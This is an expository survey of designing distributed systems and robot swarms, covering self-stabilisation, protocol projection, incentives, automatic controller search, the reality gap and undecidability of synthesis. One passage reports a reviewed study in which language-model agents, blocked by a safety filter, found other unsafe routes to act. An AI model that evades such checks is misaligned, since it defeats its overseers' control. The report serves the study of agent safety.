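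Each device runs the program in repeated rounds. In each round, it reads its sensors and the latest messages from its neighbours, evaluates the program, and broadcasts the result. Nobody has to work out the local rules separately, because in the field calculus, the small programming language on which aggregate computing rests, a program's main expression defines both the computation of the whole network and the computation on each device (*Field-based Coordination with the Share Operator*, 2019).

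Damiani and Viroli (2015), in *Type-based Self-stabilisation for Computational Fields*, use the hop count as their basic example. The global requirement is that every device should hold the number of steps between it and the nearest source, for instance an exit. If $d_i$ is the value on device $i$, the rule is

$$d_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is a source,} \\ 1 + \min_j d_j & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

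where $j$ runs over the neighbours of $i$. Suppose that five devices, A to E, stand in a line and A is at the exit. The other four begin with an infinite value, meaning that they know of no exit. If all the devices update at the same time, the correct values spread one step per round:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
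| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Now the exit at A closes and another opens at E. Nobody resets the devices, so they start from values that have become wrong:

| Rounds after the change | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every value is right again after three rounds, but some are misleading until then. In the first round after the change, B still holds 1, so a person at C who walks towards the smaller number goes to the closed exit.

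This recovery is an example of self-stabilisation. Viroli and colleagues define a network as self-stabilising if, once the sensor readings and the connections between devices stop changing, it reaches an unchanging state in finite time, and that state depends only on those readings and connections. A designer can therefore predict the final state without knowing what values the devices held earlier.

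Not every program has this property. Suppose the devices have to find the lowest temperature in the network by gossip, in which each device keeps the lowest value it has measured or received. If a faulty sensor briefly reads −40, that value spreads to every device and stays there after the sensor recovers. The hop count avoids this because a value grows by one each time it passes between devices, so an outdated value keeps growing until a correct one replaces it. Gossip passes values on unchanged, so two neighbours can keep sending an outdated one back and forth indefinitely. Viroli and colleagues note that a different program for the same task, which collects values in a fixed direction, can track the minimum when it rises as well as when it falls.

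Damiani and Viroli give a sufficient condition for self-stabilisation, based on how values may change between devices, and a way to check that condition automatically. Viroli and colleagues identify a larger part of the field calculus in which every program is self-stabilising. They also prove that certain components settle on the same final values, so a designer can swap them without changing the final result and use simulation to find out which is faster.

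The "finite time" in the proof can be very long. Suppose that A fails after the first four rounds and there is no other exit. The correct value for the other four devices is now infinity, but B reads C's value of 2 and sets its own to 3, as if the exit were three steps away. The smallest value among the four rises by only one per round. If the devices store whole numbers up to 65,535, treat the largest as infinity and complete one round per second, they will direct people towards a nonexistent exit for about 18 hours.

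The program itself can also break the assumption that inputs stop changing. One of Damiani and Viroli's applications guides people through a building by treating crowded areas as longer distances. As people follow the directions, the crowd moves and the sensor readings change, so the program may send the next people elsewhere. The recommendation could alternate between two exits. The theorem doesn't cover this feedback, because it describes only how the values respond to a given crowd.

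### Projecting a protocol onto its participants

The devices in an aggregate program all run the same code. Many distributed systems instead consist of a few programs with different jobs, such as a buyer, a seller and a shipper. Casadei and colleagues treat the methods for programming such systems as a separate field from programming large, uniform groups. One of these methods is choreography, in which the designer writes down the whole exchange of messages between the participants and then derives each participant's part from it.

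Suppose that a designer writes this protocol:

1. The buyer sends an order to the seller.
2. The seller sends a price to the buyer.
3. The buyer accepts or rejects the price.
   - If the buyer accepts, it tells the seller, the seller sends the address to the shipper, and the shipper sends a delivery date to the buyer.
   - If the buyer rejects, it tells the seller, and the exchange is over.

The global protocol looks complete because each line follows from the one before. Projection derives each participant's part by keeping only the messages that participant sends or receives.

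| Participant | If the buyer accepts | If the buyer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Send order, receive price, send acceptance, receive date | Send order, receive price, send rejection |
| Seller | Receive order, send price, receive acceptance, send address | Receive order, send price, receive rejection |
| Shipper | Receive address, send date | Nothing |

Each participant needs one program that covers both columns. The buyer's program is straightforward because the buyer makes the choice. The seller can identify the column from the message it receives. The shipper has to wait for an address in one case and stop in the other, but it receives no message indicating which case applies. No single program for the shipper can do both, so the projection fails, and a projection tool can report the fault before anything runs.

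If a developer wrote the three programs by hand, the shipper's program would probably wait for an address and then send a date. It would pass every test in which the buyer accepts, but after a rejection it would wait forever, perhaps with a van reserved. A time limit would end the wait, but the shipper can't tell a rejection from a buyer who is slow to decide. If it gives up after two days and the buyer accepts on the third, the address arrives too late.

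All three projections exist once we add a cancellation message, which the seller sends to the shipper when the buyer rejects the price. The shipper's program now waits for a message from the seller, replies with a date if the message contains an address, and stops if it is a cancellation.

Multiparty session types use this idea to check code. Each participant's projection becomes a type that specifies which messages its program may send and receive, and in what order. A compiler then checks the program against this type. If all the programs pass, standard results guarantee that no participant ever receives a kind of message it can't handle and that the participants never all end up waiting for one another. The basic theory assumes that all messages arrive, that messages from one participant to another arrive in the order they were sent, and that no participant crashes. If the shipper crashes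 after receiving the address, for example, the buyer waits forever for the date.

The guarantee also applies to only one exchange at a time. Two exchanges that are each correct can still block each other if the two programs involved run them in opposite orders, each needing to finish one before starting the other. A type describes the kind of a message, not its truth, so a seller that quotes ten times the right price still passes the check.

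This last limitation matters more with language-model agents. A compiler can't check that a language model will follow a protocol, but a developer can place an ordinary program between the model and the network that accepts only the messages the protocol permits at that point. The model chooses among those messages and fills in their contents. This preserves the order of messages as long as the model eventually chooses one, but the model may still invent the contents, such as a delivery date.

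A language model could also write the protocol from a description in English, but it might get the meaning wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents built on language models, and they consider specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language describes planning tasks rather than message protocols, so the figures may not carry over. Projection can't detect this kind of error, however. A protocol in which the seller ships the goods before the buyer has seen the price can be consistent, and its projections would reproduce the mistake.

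### Agents that the designer does not write

So far the designer has controlled every agent's program. In an open system, other people own and program the agents, and the designer can influence the agents only through norms, which are rules about what they may do, or through what they stand to gain.

*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) presents a formal method for checking norms against other norms. It uses rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", for example that a certain piece of paper counts as money in the European Union. A program can use such rules to work out whether a lower-level regulation could apply in a way that violates a higher-level one, and can look for the smallest change that removes the conflict. King developed the method as part of a project to build sensor networks from devices that already belong to different owners. The method can establish that a set of rules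 complies with the rules above it, but it does not predict whether the owners will obey them.

A system can enforce a norm by blocking forbidden actions, but the group may still not achieve its purpose. In one study reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, language-model agents carried out transactions using software tools. A filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of one kind of task, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main claims as very uncertain.

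Incentives are useful when the designer lacks information that the agents have. Suppose a delivery should go to whichever of three independently owned robots can make it most cheaply, and their true costs, which only the owners know, are 4, 6 and 9 euros. If the lowest bidder is paid what it bid, the first robot's owner has a reason to bid just under 6. If that owner misjudges the competition and bids 7, the job goes to the wrong robot.

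The designer can remove this reason to inflate bids by paying the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid. The first robot then bids 4 and receives 6. Its bid affects whether it gets the job but not how much it receives, so an inflated bid can only lose it a profitable job, and a bid below cost can only win it a job at a loss. The designer has started from a requirement about the whole group and derived a payment rule that gives each owner a reason to bid honestly.

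This result assumes that owners know their costs, care only about their own earnings and don't cooperate with one another. If the owners of the two cheaper robots agree that the second will bid just under 9 euros, the delivery still goes to the cheapest robot, but the price rises from 6 to almost 9 euros.

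## Composing local rules, by hand and by automatic search

For most swarm tasks, designers have no method for deriving the local rules from the requirement. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (Kuckling, 2023) describes manual trial and error as the most common way to design a swarm. The main alternative is to have a search program try out candidate rules.

### Adjusting the rules by hand

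Kernbach (2011), in *Swarmrobot.org*, describes bottom-up design as a loop of changes with many simulations between them, much like the "code-and-fix" that Brambilla and colleagues wanted to replace. The controller is often a finite-state machine. Each state is a behaviour, such as wandering, and certain conditions make the robot switch between states. The designer chooses the behaviours first, then the conditions for switching.

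Take the aggregation task again, this time with 20 robots and four spots. The designer chooses two behaviours, wandering and standing still, and two switching rules:

- **Join:** a wandering robot that drives onto a spot stops there.
- **Leave:** a robot on a spot with $k$ robots, itself included, starts wandering again with probability $p/k^2$ in each second.

Each robot in a cluster of $k$ robots on the same spot leaves with probability $p/k^2$ per second, so a robot with one companion is a quarter as likely to leave as a robot alone. The cluster therefore loses an average of $p/k$ robots per second. If a wandering robot has a probability of 0.002 per second of reaching any given spot, the cluster also gains an average of 0.002 robots per second for each wandering robot.

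| $p$ | What the swarm tends to do |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | Forms several clusters, for instance four of four or five robots each |
| 0.12 | Forms one cluster of about 16, with a few robots wandering |
| 0.25 | Forms no lasting cluster |

At $p = 0.25$, a cluster of ten does better than any other size, but it still loses 0.025 robots per second and gains only 0.020. At $p = 0.12$, a cluster that reaches four robots tends to grow, but two equal clusters can't both last because too few robots are left wandering to replace those that leave. The limit is $p = 0.1$ for two equal clusters and $p = 0.2$ for a single one, so a small change in $p$ near either value can change how many clusters last.

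At 0.02 the swarm stays split partly because it has too little time to merge. A larger cluster loses robots more slowly than a smaller one, so it should eventually absorb the others. But two clusters of nine would each lose a robot only about once every seven and a half minutes, so a ten-minute trial would probably end with the swarm still divided. At 0.12, a designer who watched for only two minutes might discard a rule that works, because most clusters break up before they reach four robots. A lone robot leaves after about 8 seconds on average, while the next one takes about 26 seconds to arrive.

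The loop can also miss an assumption built into the simulation. In an example from Kernbach, a robot finds food and broadcasts this, and the others pass the message on until the whole swarm knows. But they can't go to the food, because the first robot doesn't know its own position. If the simulator gave every robot its coordinates, the rules would work in simulation but fail on real robots.

Kuckling notes that manual design often gives reasonably good results but is slow, error-prone and dependent on the designer's skill. It is also not guaranteed to reach a satisfactory result in the time available.

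### Reusing rules with a known effect

A design pattern saves some of this work. It records a recurring problem, a local rule that solves it, the rule's effect on the group, and the conditions under which people have observed or proved that effect. The leaving rule above could be the basis of a pattern for choosing one place among several equivalent ones, with robots less likely to leave a place when other robots are there. A useful entry would also give the range of $p$ that works and explain how that range depends on the size of the swarm and the arena.

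A designer who needs robots to choose a charging station could start from this pattern and adjust one number instead of inventing a mechanism. However, the pattern's effect is known only when it is used alone, and may not hold when it is combined with others. In the larger swarms that Brambilla and colleagues simulated, for example, the sensible rule of avoiding collisions interfered with gathering. Kuckling cites several design patterns and principled methods, but finds that all of them depend on specific assumptions and that nobody has yet proposed a general methodology.

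### Letting a program search for the rules

In automatic design, a program searches for the controller that gives the whole swarm the best score in simulation. The score might be the number of robots on a black spot at the end of a run. Usually every robot runs the same controller.

Neuroevolution is the traditional form of automatic search. The controller is a neural network that multiplies sensor readings by adjustable weights and combines the results to set wheel speeds. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version called EvoStick. Its network has 25 inputs, covering nearby obstacles, light, floor colour and neighbouring robots, and two outputs, one for each wheel, which makes 50 weights. The search begins with 100 random sets of weights and scores each in simulation.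 It keeps the best 20 unchanged, replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20, and repeats.

The network can in principle produce a huge variety of responses, so nobody has to think of a behaviour in advance. For the same reason, people can rarely tell from the weights what the robot will do.

*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method of automatic modular design, in which a program assembles finite-state machines from modules that people have already written. Its first version, Vanilla, has six behaviours: exploring, stopping, moving towards or away from light, and moving towards or away from neighbours. It also has six conditions for switching between behaviours, which depend on the floor colour, the number of neighbours or a fixed probability. A controller can have up to four states, with up to four transitions out of each. The program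 searches among combinations of states, transitions and their numerical settings. It could therefore discover something close to the aggregation rule above by combining "explore", "stop" and a condition that makes leaving less likely when there are more neighbours.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning adjusts controllers through rewards agents receive as they act. Its main difficulty is credit assignment. If eight robots push a box and all receive the same reward when it arrives, a robot that pushed against the others is rewarded for doing so. A designer can reward each robot separately, for instance for pushing in the right direction, but then has to work out which individual actions help the group. Kuckling reports that most studies still assign credit by hand.

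Learning is also difficult because each robot's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. Treating the swarm as a single learner would avoid this, but the number of joint actions becomes enormous, about 95 trillion for twenty robots with five possible actions each. A common compromise is to train the controller in simulation, where a central program uses every robot's observations to improve it. The finished controller takes only one robot's own observations as input, so the swarm needs no central computer when it operates.

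This technique has had little use in swarm robotics. Kuckling lists three studies, none of which used more than ten robots. Only the earliest study, which used four, ran on real robots.

All these methods combine top-down and bottom-up design. They score the behaviour of the whole group, but can determine a candidate's effect on the group only by running it, so their predictions are of the simulation-only grade. Kernbach's classification reflects this mixture, listing evolutionary search as a top-down technique in one passage and as a separate approach in another.

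### Automatic design against human designers

Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, compared four ways of programming 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7 cm across:

- Vanilla, which assembled modules automatically
- EvoStick, which evolved neural networks
- human experts who could write any program they liked
- human experts who could use only Vanilla's modules

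Five researchers, each with about two years' experience in swarm robotics, devised one task apiece without knowing which modules Vanilla had. The tasks included gathering in a shelter open on one side, covering an arena while avoiding forbidden areas, and spreading out as far as possible while staying connected. Each researcher then spent four hours on somebody else's task as an unconstrained designer and, the next day, four hours on another as a constrained one. The automatic methods had 200,000 simulations per task. Running that many two-minute trials on real robots would take about nine months without a break, but a computing cluster finished the simulations in 2 hours and 20 minutes.

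Nobody could test on real robots during the design phase. In the final trials, with ten runs per method and task, the experts restricted to modules ranked first overall and Vanilla came second. EvoStick and the unconstrained experts both ranked significantly lower. The unconstrained experts' programs also performed worse in reality than in simulation, which suggests that the reality gap isn't limited to automatic design.

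The restricted experts' advantage surprised Francesca and colleagues, but practice may explain part of it, because every expert worked without restrictions on the first day and with modules on the second. Each human result for a task also came from a single person, and the experts co-authored the study.

Since the restricted experts and Vanilla used the same modules, the difference between them had to come from how each combined and tuned those modules. In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) therefore kept the modules and replaced the search algorithm with a more powerful one. The new method, Chocolate, outperformed both Vanilla and the human designers on the same five tasks. The two studies totalled 350 runs with 20 robots. This is good evidence that a program can beat a person who has half a working day and no access to the robots, but it doesn't show what an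 expert could do with a month and robots to test on.

People may be at a particular disadvantage when they don't know how their robots' surroundings respond. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) had search programs and three human designers create controllers for five "shepherd" robots that had to gather, scatter or herd ten "sheep" robots. Some sheep approached shepherds showing magenta, some fled from shepherds showing cyan, and some did both. Neither the programs nor the designers received the sheep's rules, so they had to discover them in simulation.

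Three missions and three kinds of sheep gave nine scenarios. Two automatic methods, one modular and one neuroevolutionary, each produced ten controllers per scenario, with 100,000 simulations for each. The human designers produced one controller per scenario from the same modules as the modular method. Both automatic methods did significantly better than the humans, who mostly had the shepherds push the sheep by approaching them and seldom used the colours. In one automatic solution, the shepherds showed cyan while circling near the walls, which drove the sheep into a group in the middle.

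The experiment didn't detect a difference between the two automatic methods, but it was run entirely in simulation, where neural networks tend to perform best.

### The reality gap

Hasselmann and colleagues tested how far simulation can mislead a designer. They compared nine neuroevolutionary methods, including several more sophisticated than EvoStick, on five missions with 20 e-pucks. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, with 200,000 simulations allowed per controller. For comparison, they also tested Chocolate and a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns by a random amount.

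In simulation, all nine methods clearly beat the random walk, and some matched or exceeded Chocolate. On real robots they were only marginally better than the random walk and significantly worse than Chocolate, whose performance fell much less. The differences between simple and sophisticated neuroevolution also disappeared on the robots, so simulated scores were a poor basis for choosing between them.

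The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and reality, so the simulator was accurate enough for at least one ordinary kind of movement. This counts against the obvious explanation, a poor simulator. However, the simulator was less accurate when robots touched. Simulated robots slid past one another and along walls, while real ones tended to get stuck. Real robots also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, so the neat circles they followed together in simulation became irregular.

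Hasselmann and colleagues interpret the gap as a form of overfitting, in which a search adapts a controller to peculiarities of the simulator. A simplified calculation shows why searching makes such errors worse. Suppose that 1,000 controllers would all score 100 on real robots, but each simulated score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best simulated score will be about 132, so the controller that the search selects will score about 32 points lower on the robots. A random walk avoids this effect because nobody selected it for its simulated score.

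Ready-made modules can reduce the misjudgement itself. In AutoMoDe, every behaviour that moves the robot includes obstacle avoidance, so the search has little opportunity to build a strategy around sliding along a wall. If such restrictions cut the standard deviation in the example to 3 points, the drop would be about 10 points. For this reason, AutoMoDe accepts a narrower range of behaviours in return for ones that carry over more reliably.

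Kuckling points out that the choice of modules limits the missions a method can handle, and that writing new modules for each mission would amount to manual design again. In the 2014 experiment, for example, EvoStick did better than Vanilla at spreading out as a connected network. On that task Vanilla, not EvoStick, had trouble crossing the reality gap.

Moving a controller to a different robot raises a similar problem. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) used the e-puck and the Mercator, which is about three times as large and has equivalent sensors. Chocolate and EvoStick each produced ten controllers per mission for each robot, giving 120 controllers across three missions. In simulation, EvoStick's controllers outperformed Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for, but Chocolate's did better after a transfer to the other robot.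 Chocolate's controllers also transferred better on physical robots.

The best results came from running the design method again for the new robot, which usually takes little effort once a simulator exists. Unexpectedly, EvoStick did better on physical Mercators than on physical e-pucks, even though its developers had designed it for e-pucks. The size of the reality gap therefore depends on the robot as well as the method. Each group had only three robots, so the study provides little evidence about transfer in large swarms.

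Researchers at IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory that developed AutoMoDe, ran or took part in all these comparisons involving it. The repeated tests on new tasks make the result more credible, but they don't replace tests by another laboratory using its own robots and simulator.

### When the search exploits the score

A search program optimises the score as written, which may differ from what the designer meant. One of the missions in Hasselmann and colleagues' experiment was to drive through a gate from north to south as often as possible. Its score is

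$$F = K - K',$$

where $K$ counts crossings in the right direction and $K'$ counts crossings in the wrong one.

Suppose the designer had counted only $K$. A robot could then shuttle back and forth in the gate. With one crossing every four seconds, it would make 15 correct crossings in a two-minute run, and the 15 wrong ones would not lower its score. A robot that drove around the gate after each crossing might take 30 seconds per circuit and score only 4, so the search would favour the shuttling robot. Subtracting $K'$ reduces the shuttling robot's score to zero.

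The shepherding study has a loophole that is harder to notice. Its score for scattering the sheep is their average distance from their common centre at the end of the run. Ten sheep spaced evenly around the wall get a high score, but so do two tight groups of five at opposite sides of the arena, because the common centre then lies halfway between them. The shepherds that Garzón Ramos and Birattari describe did spread the sheep along the edges, although the score alone didn't require it.

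A score can also give the search too little guidance. If it counts only completed trips between a food source and a nest, nearly all random controllers score zero, so the scores don't show which are closer to working. Kuckling calls this the bootstrapping problem. Partial credit for reaching the food would help, but then a robot could collect points by repeatedly driving on and off the food source. In a related problem, deception, the score leads the search to a mediocre behaviour that no small change improves. In the aggregation task, for example, scoring the average number of companions might lead to two stable clusters, because the first robots to leave either cluster would lower the score.

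Designers usually repair such scores by adding what they know about the task, so writing the score takes some of the skill that automatic design was supposed to replace. Novelty search avoids deception by looking for behaviours that differ from any it has already found, regardless of their score. Kuckling reports that this works for simple behaviours but that, for complex ones, it hasn't matched searches that use a mission-specific score.

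Another option is to show the program the desired result. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) gave their method, Demo-Cho, five examples of where the robots should end up. Demo-Cho infers a score from the examples, uses Chocolate to design a controller for that score, compares the robots' final positions with the examples, adjusts the score, then repeats the process. Across four missions with 20 robots, it performed about as well in simulation as methods that were given the true score, but it was allowed fifty times as many simulations. All the methods did worse on real robots than in simulation.

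Examples of final positions suit a task such as gathering on a spot, but they can't specify how many trips the robots should make. The inferred score may also reward something that the examples have in common only by accident.

A language model can take over writing either the controller or the score. To write a controller, the model receives a description of the task and the robot's sensors and returns a program. A simulator runs the program on the whole swarm, and the model revises it based on the results. This could start closer to a solution than random weights do, because the model can draw on published rules such as the one for aggregation. People can also read the resulting code.

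Reading the code doesn't reveal what the group will do, though. The aggregation programs with $p = 0.02$ and $p = 0.12$ differ only in that number, and both look reasonable. If the same model writes both the controller and the score, a misunderstanding of the task can enter both, and a high score will seem to confirm that the controller is right.

### What simple local rules do well

Bottom-up design can work with very little hardware. Kuckling describes an aggregation controller for robots that have a single sensor with only two possible readings. Francesca and colleagues note that Gauci and colleagues had to tune only six parameters for a task in which robots push objects together. Robots like these need no map, radio network or central computer.

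Local rules also limit how much each robot needs to communicate. A swarm of 1,000 robots has 499,500 pairs, but each robot responds only to those within reach. It therefore has roughly as much to process in a swarm of 1,000 as in one of 100, if the robots are no more crowded. New robots can join without anyone reassigning the work, and no robot has a role that only it can fill.

These are good reasons to expect a swarm to tolerate failures, but its behaviour can still depend on how many robots it has. The aggregation rule with $p = 0.12$ gathers 20 robots. If five break down and are removed, the other 15 cannot sustain a cluster of any size, even though they all work perfectly and no single robot was essential. A cluster of seven, for example, gains 0.016 robots per second from the eight still wandering and loses 0.017.

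Hasselmann and colleagues observed that real robots' behaviour departed further from the simulation as more of them crowded into one area. A controller that works for 20 robots may therefore need testing again with 10 and with 50, in both the same arena and a larger one, before anyone can call it scalable.

Laboratory tests also leave out much of what a deployed swarm would meet. In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) call finding the rules for one collective behaviour a "puzzle" and building a general design method a "problem". They describe large swarms that work in the real world as still "a mess", because the rules depend on factors that designers can't settle separately, including people and other machines nearby, safety measures, regulation and cost. Any score or simulator for such a swarm would have to account for all of these.

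## What cannot be derived or predicted in general

Better methods may replace search and simulation for many design tasks, but some proofs show that no method can work for all of them. Each proof covers a class of problems, and its assumptions determine where a designer can still hope for a guarantee.

Most of these proofs rely on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Running the program doesn't settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year may finish the next day or never. One can prove that a design method is impossible by showing that it would also solve the halting problem.

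### From specification to program

*The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (Edmonds and Bryson, 2004) applies this argument both to finding a program that meets a formal specification and to checking whether a given program meets one.

If all programs and all inputs are numbered, then for any number $n$ there is a table with a row for each of the first $n$ programs and a column for each of the first $n$ inputs. An entry is 1 if that program halts on that input and 0 if it doesn't. A program that stores this table exists, because the table is finite. The storing program is also easy to specify, since any formal language that can express basic arithmetic can express the condition that an entry is 1 exactly when the program in its row halts on the input in its column.

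No translator can turn every specification into a program. If one could, we could find out whether program 7 halts on input 12 by specifying the table for $n = 12$, translating the specification and looking up the entry. This would solve the halting problem. A general checker can't exist either, because it could solve the same problem by testing the $2^{144}$ ways to fill a 12-by-12 table with zeros and ones until it found the right one.

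The programs in this proof are lookup tables, which are among the simplest programs. All the difficulty comes from the specification, which depends on what other programs will do with no limit on time. Edmonds and Bryson point out that almost all realistic applications require arithmetic. But a designer can use a specification language that has enough arithmetic for a delivery schedule and cannot express whether an arbitrary program halts.

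In their other example, the difficulty comes from the agents. Each agent in a "GASP" system has a store that holds a whole number of units and grows by one at every time step. An agent follows one plan at a time from a fixed list. Under each plan, it gives units to certain agents, then chooses its next plan by testing whether some agent's store is empty.

These agents can do arithmetic. Suppose that agent A holds 2 and agent B holds 3, and a third agent collects discarded units.

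1. In plan 1, A keeps its new unit and B discards its own, so A grows by one and B stays the same.
2. In plan 2, A discards one unit and B discards two, so A stays the same and B shrinks by one. If B is now empty, both agents go to plan 3. Otherwise they return to plan 1.
3. In plan 3, both agents discard one unit at every step, so nothing changes.

After three rounds of plans 1 and 2, A holds 5 and B holds 0, so the system has added 2 and 3. Edmonds and Bryson outline a proof that, with enough agents and plans, such a system can compute anything a computer can. No general method can therefore determine whether agent B's store will ever be empty. The proof assumes stores with no upper limit, which no physical robot has. It also assumes that every agent can test every other agent's store, so the rules aren't local.

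### Two programs that cannot see each other

A more restricted specification language helps when there is only one program to design. Temporal logic can express requirements about the order of events, such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". For a single program that sees all the inputs, an automatic procedure called synthesis takes any such specification and either constructs a program that satisfies it or reports that none exists.

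*Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) studies the same problem for several programs that must jointly satisfy one specification. The problem is undecidable even for two programs if each receives its own input and neither can observe the other. *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) sets out the proof step by step.

Take any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A configuration is a complete description of the machine at one moment. Each of the two programs occasionally receives a start signal and must then print one configuration. The specification requires the following:

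- On its first signal, a program prints the machine's initial configuration.
- If both programs start printing at the same moment and have received equally many signals, they print the same configuration.
- If they start at the same moment and one of them has received one signal more, it prints the configuration that comes directly after the other's.

The specification can assume that the numbers of signals the two programs have received never differ by more than one. But neither program has access to the other's count. When program A receives its second signal, program B may be receiving its first. B will then print the initial configuration, so A must print the second. When B receives its third signal, A may be receiving its second, so B must print the third configuration. To be right in every case, each program has to print the machine's entire run in order. If the specification also requires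 each program to print the halting state eventually, suitable programs exist exactly when the machine halts.

Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005) showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that synthesis is undecidable exactly when the arrangement of programs contains an information fork, in which two programs receive information from the environment and neither can fully work out what the other has received. Synthesis is decidable for a pipeline, because every program in it knows at least as much about the environment as the programs further along. It also becomes decidable for Pnueli and Rosner's arrangement if one of the programs receives both inputs.

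Even a decidable problem can take too long to solve in practice. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Synthesizing Distributed Systems*, describe the time needed for arrangements like the pipeline as nonelementary, which means that no fixed stack of exponentials, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$, bounds it. A robot swarm will nearly always contain information forks, because each robot senses surroundings that the others can't.

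*Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the robots can't always remove the forks by sharing all their information if messages can go missing. In the paper's model, two programs send each other their complete histories in every round, and at least one of the two messages always arrives, but synthesis is still undecidable. A program that receives the other's message can't tell whether its own also arrived, and this uncertainty accumulates. After ten rounds there are 59,049 possible patterns of delivery, and they form a chain in which any two neighbouring patterns look the same to one of the programs.

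Bollig and colleagues also show that, for any restriction on message loss that a finite automaton can describe, the problem is decidable exactly when the two programs can reach agreement repeatedly, each time within a fixed number of rounds. They can do so if, for example, messages from the first program always arrive, because both can then adopt the first program's value. A designer who wants automatic synthesis therefore has a reason to make one link reliable.

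When a synthesis problem is undecidable, designers can also use a search that may never end. Bounded synthesis, which Jacobs and Bloem adapt to rings of identical programs, looks for a solution of limited size and raises the limit if it finds none. If a finite solution exists, the search eventually finds it. Otherwise, it runs forever, and the designer can't tell whether the search will never end or just needs more time. The number of possible controllers also grows quickly with the number of states. With one input bit and one output bit, there are about $10^{26}$ possible controllers with ten states, so the method translates the problem into a logical formula for a solver instead of trying controllers one at a time.

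### Finding the best policies for two agents

Some design problems have only finitely many candidate solutions, so a computer could in principle try them all. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) examines how hard such a problem can be. In its model, the agents' actions together change the state of the world with known probabilities and earn a shared reward. Each agent then receives its own observation. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible sequence of observations. The problem is to decide whether any set of policies, one for each agent, earns at least a given average reward within a fixed number of steps.

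If a robot working in a team receives one bit before each of ten actions, it can encounter 2,046 different sequences of observations. If it chooses between two actions each time, it has $2^{2046}$ possible policies, a number with 616 digits. A robot working alone has just as many, but it can summarise its observations as a set of probabilities for the current state and plan from those. Two robots working together can't plan from such summaries alone, because the best action for one also depends on what the other has seen and will therefore do.

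The proof of hardness uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether a square board of a given size can be filled with given types of tile, when the tile in one corner is prescribed and rules limit which types may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a task for two agents. Each agent learns one randomly chosen position on the board and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, incompatible tiles for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the prescribed corner. Since neither knows the other's position, they can be certain of losing nothing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board.

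Forty binary digits are enough to specify a position on a board with about a million squares along each side, but a tiling of that board has over a trillion tiles. A small control problem can therefore encode a very large tiling puzzle. The tiling puzzle is complete for the class NEXP, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. As a result, no algorithm can solve every case of the control problem in polynomial time. Most theorists also believe that some problems in NEXP cannot be solved in exponential time. If they are right, the worst cases of the control problem take more than exponential time.

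The result holds even when the two agents' observations together reveal the complete state of the world. The problem is hard because the information is divided between them, and a central controller with both sets of observations would have a far easier problem. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify restricted classes of the problem, some solvable in polynomial time. They study, for instance, agents whose actions don't affect one another's movements or observations.

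Bernstein and colleagues' result concerns the best possible policies in the hardest cases. Automatic methods that search for swarm controllers avoid it by accepting any controller that scores well, but they generally don't show how much better another controller might have been.

### Simple rules with no general forecast

The obstacles to bottom-up prediction appear in systems much simpler than a robot swarm. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Berlekamp, Conway and Guy showed in 1982 that streams of gliders can act as signals and their collisions as logic gates, so a large enough pattern can work as a computer.

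Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110, which updates a single row of cells, can also carry out any computation. Under this rule, a cell at 0 copies its right-hand neighbour, and a cell at 1 stays at 1 unless both its neighbours are also 1. A line of stationary agents that each hold one bit and read only their two neighbours' bits could run it, so restricting agents to local rules does not rule out undecidability.

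A starting pattern can therefore contain a program, arranged so that a particular signal appears if the program halts. No general method can determine from the starting pattern whether that signal will ever appear. This result depends on unlimited space, a free choice of starting pattern and a question with no time limit. Whether a given cell will be 1 after 1,000 steps is decidable, because running the rule for 1,000 steps gives the answer.

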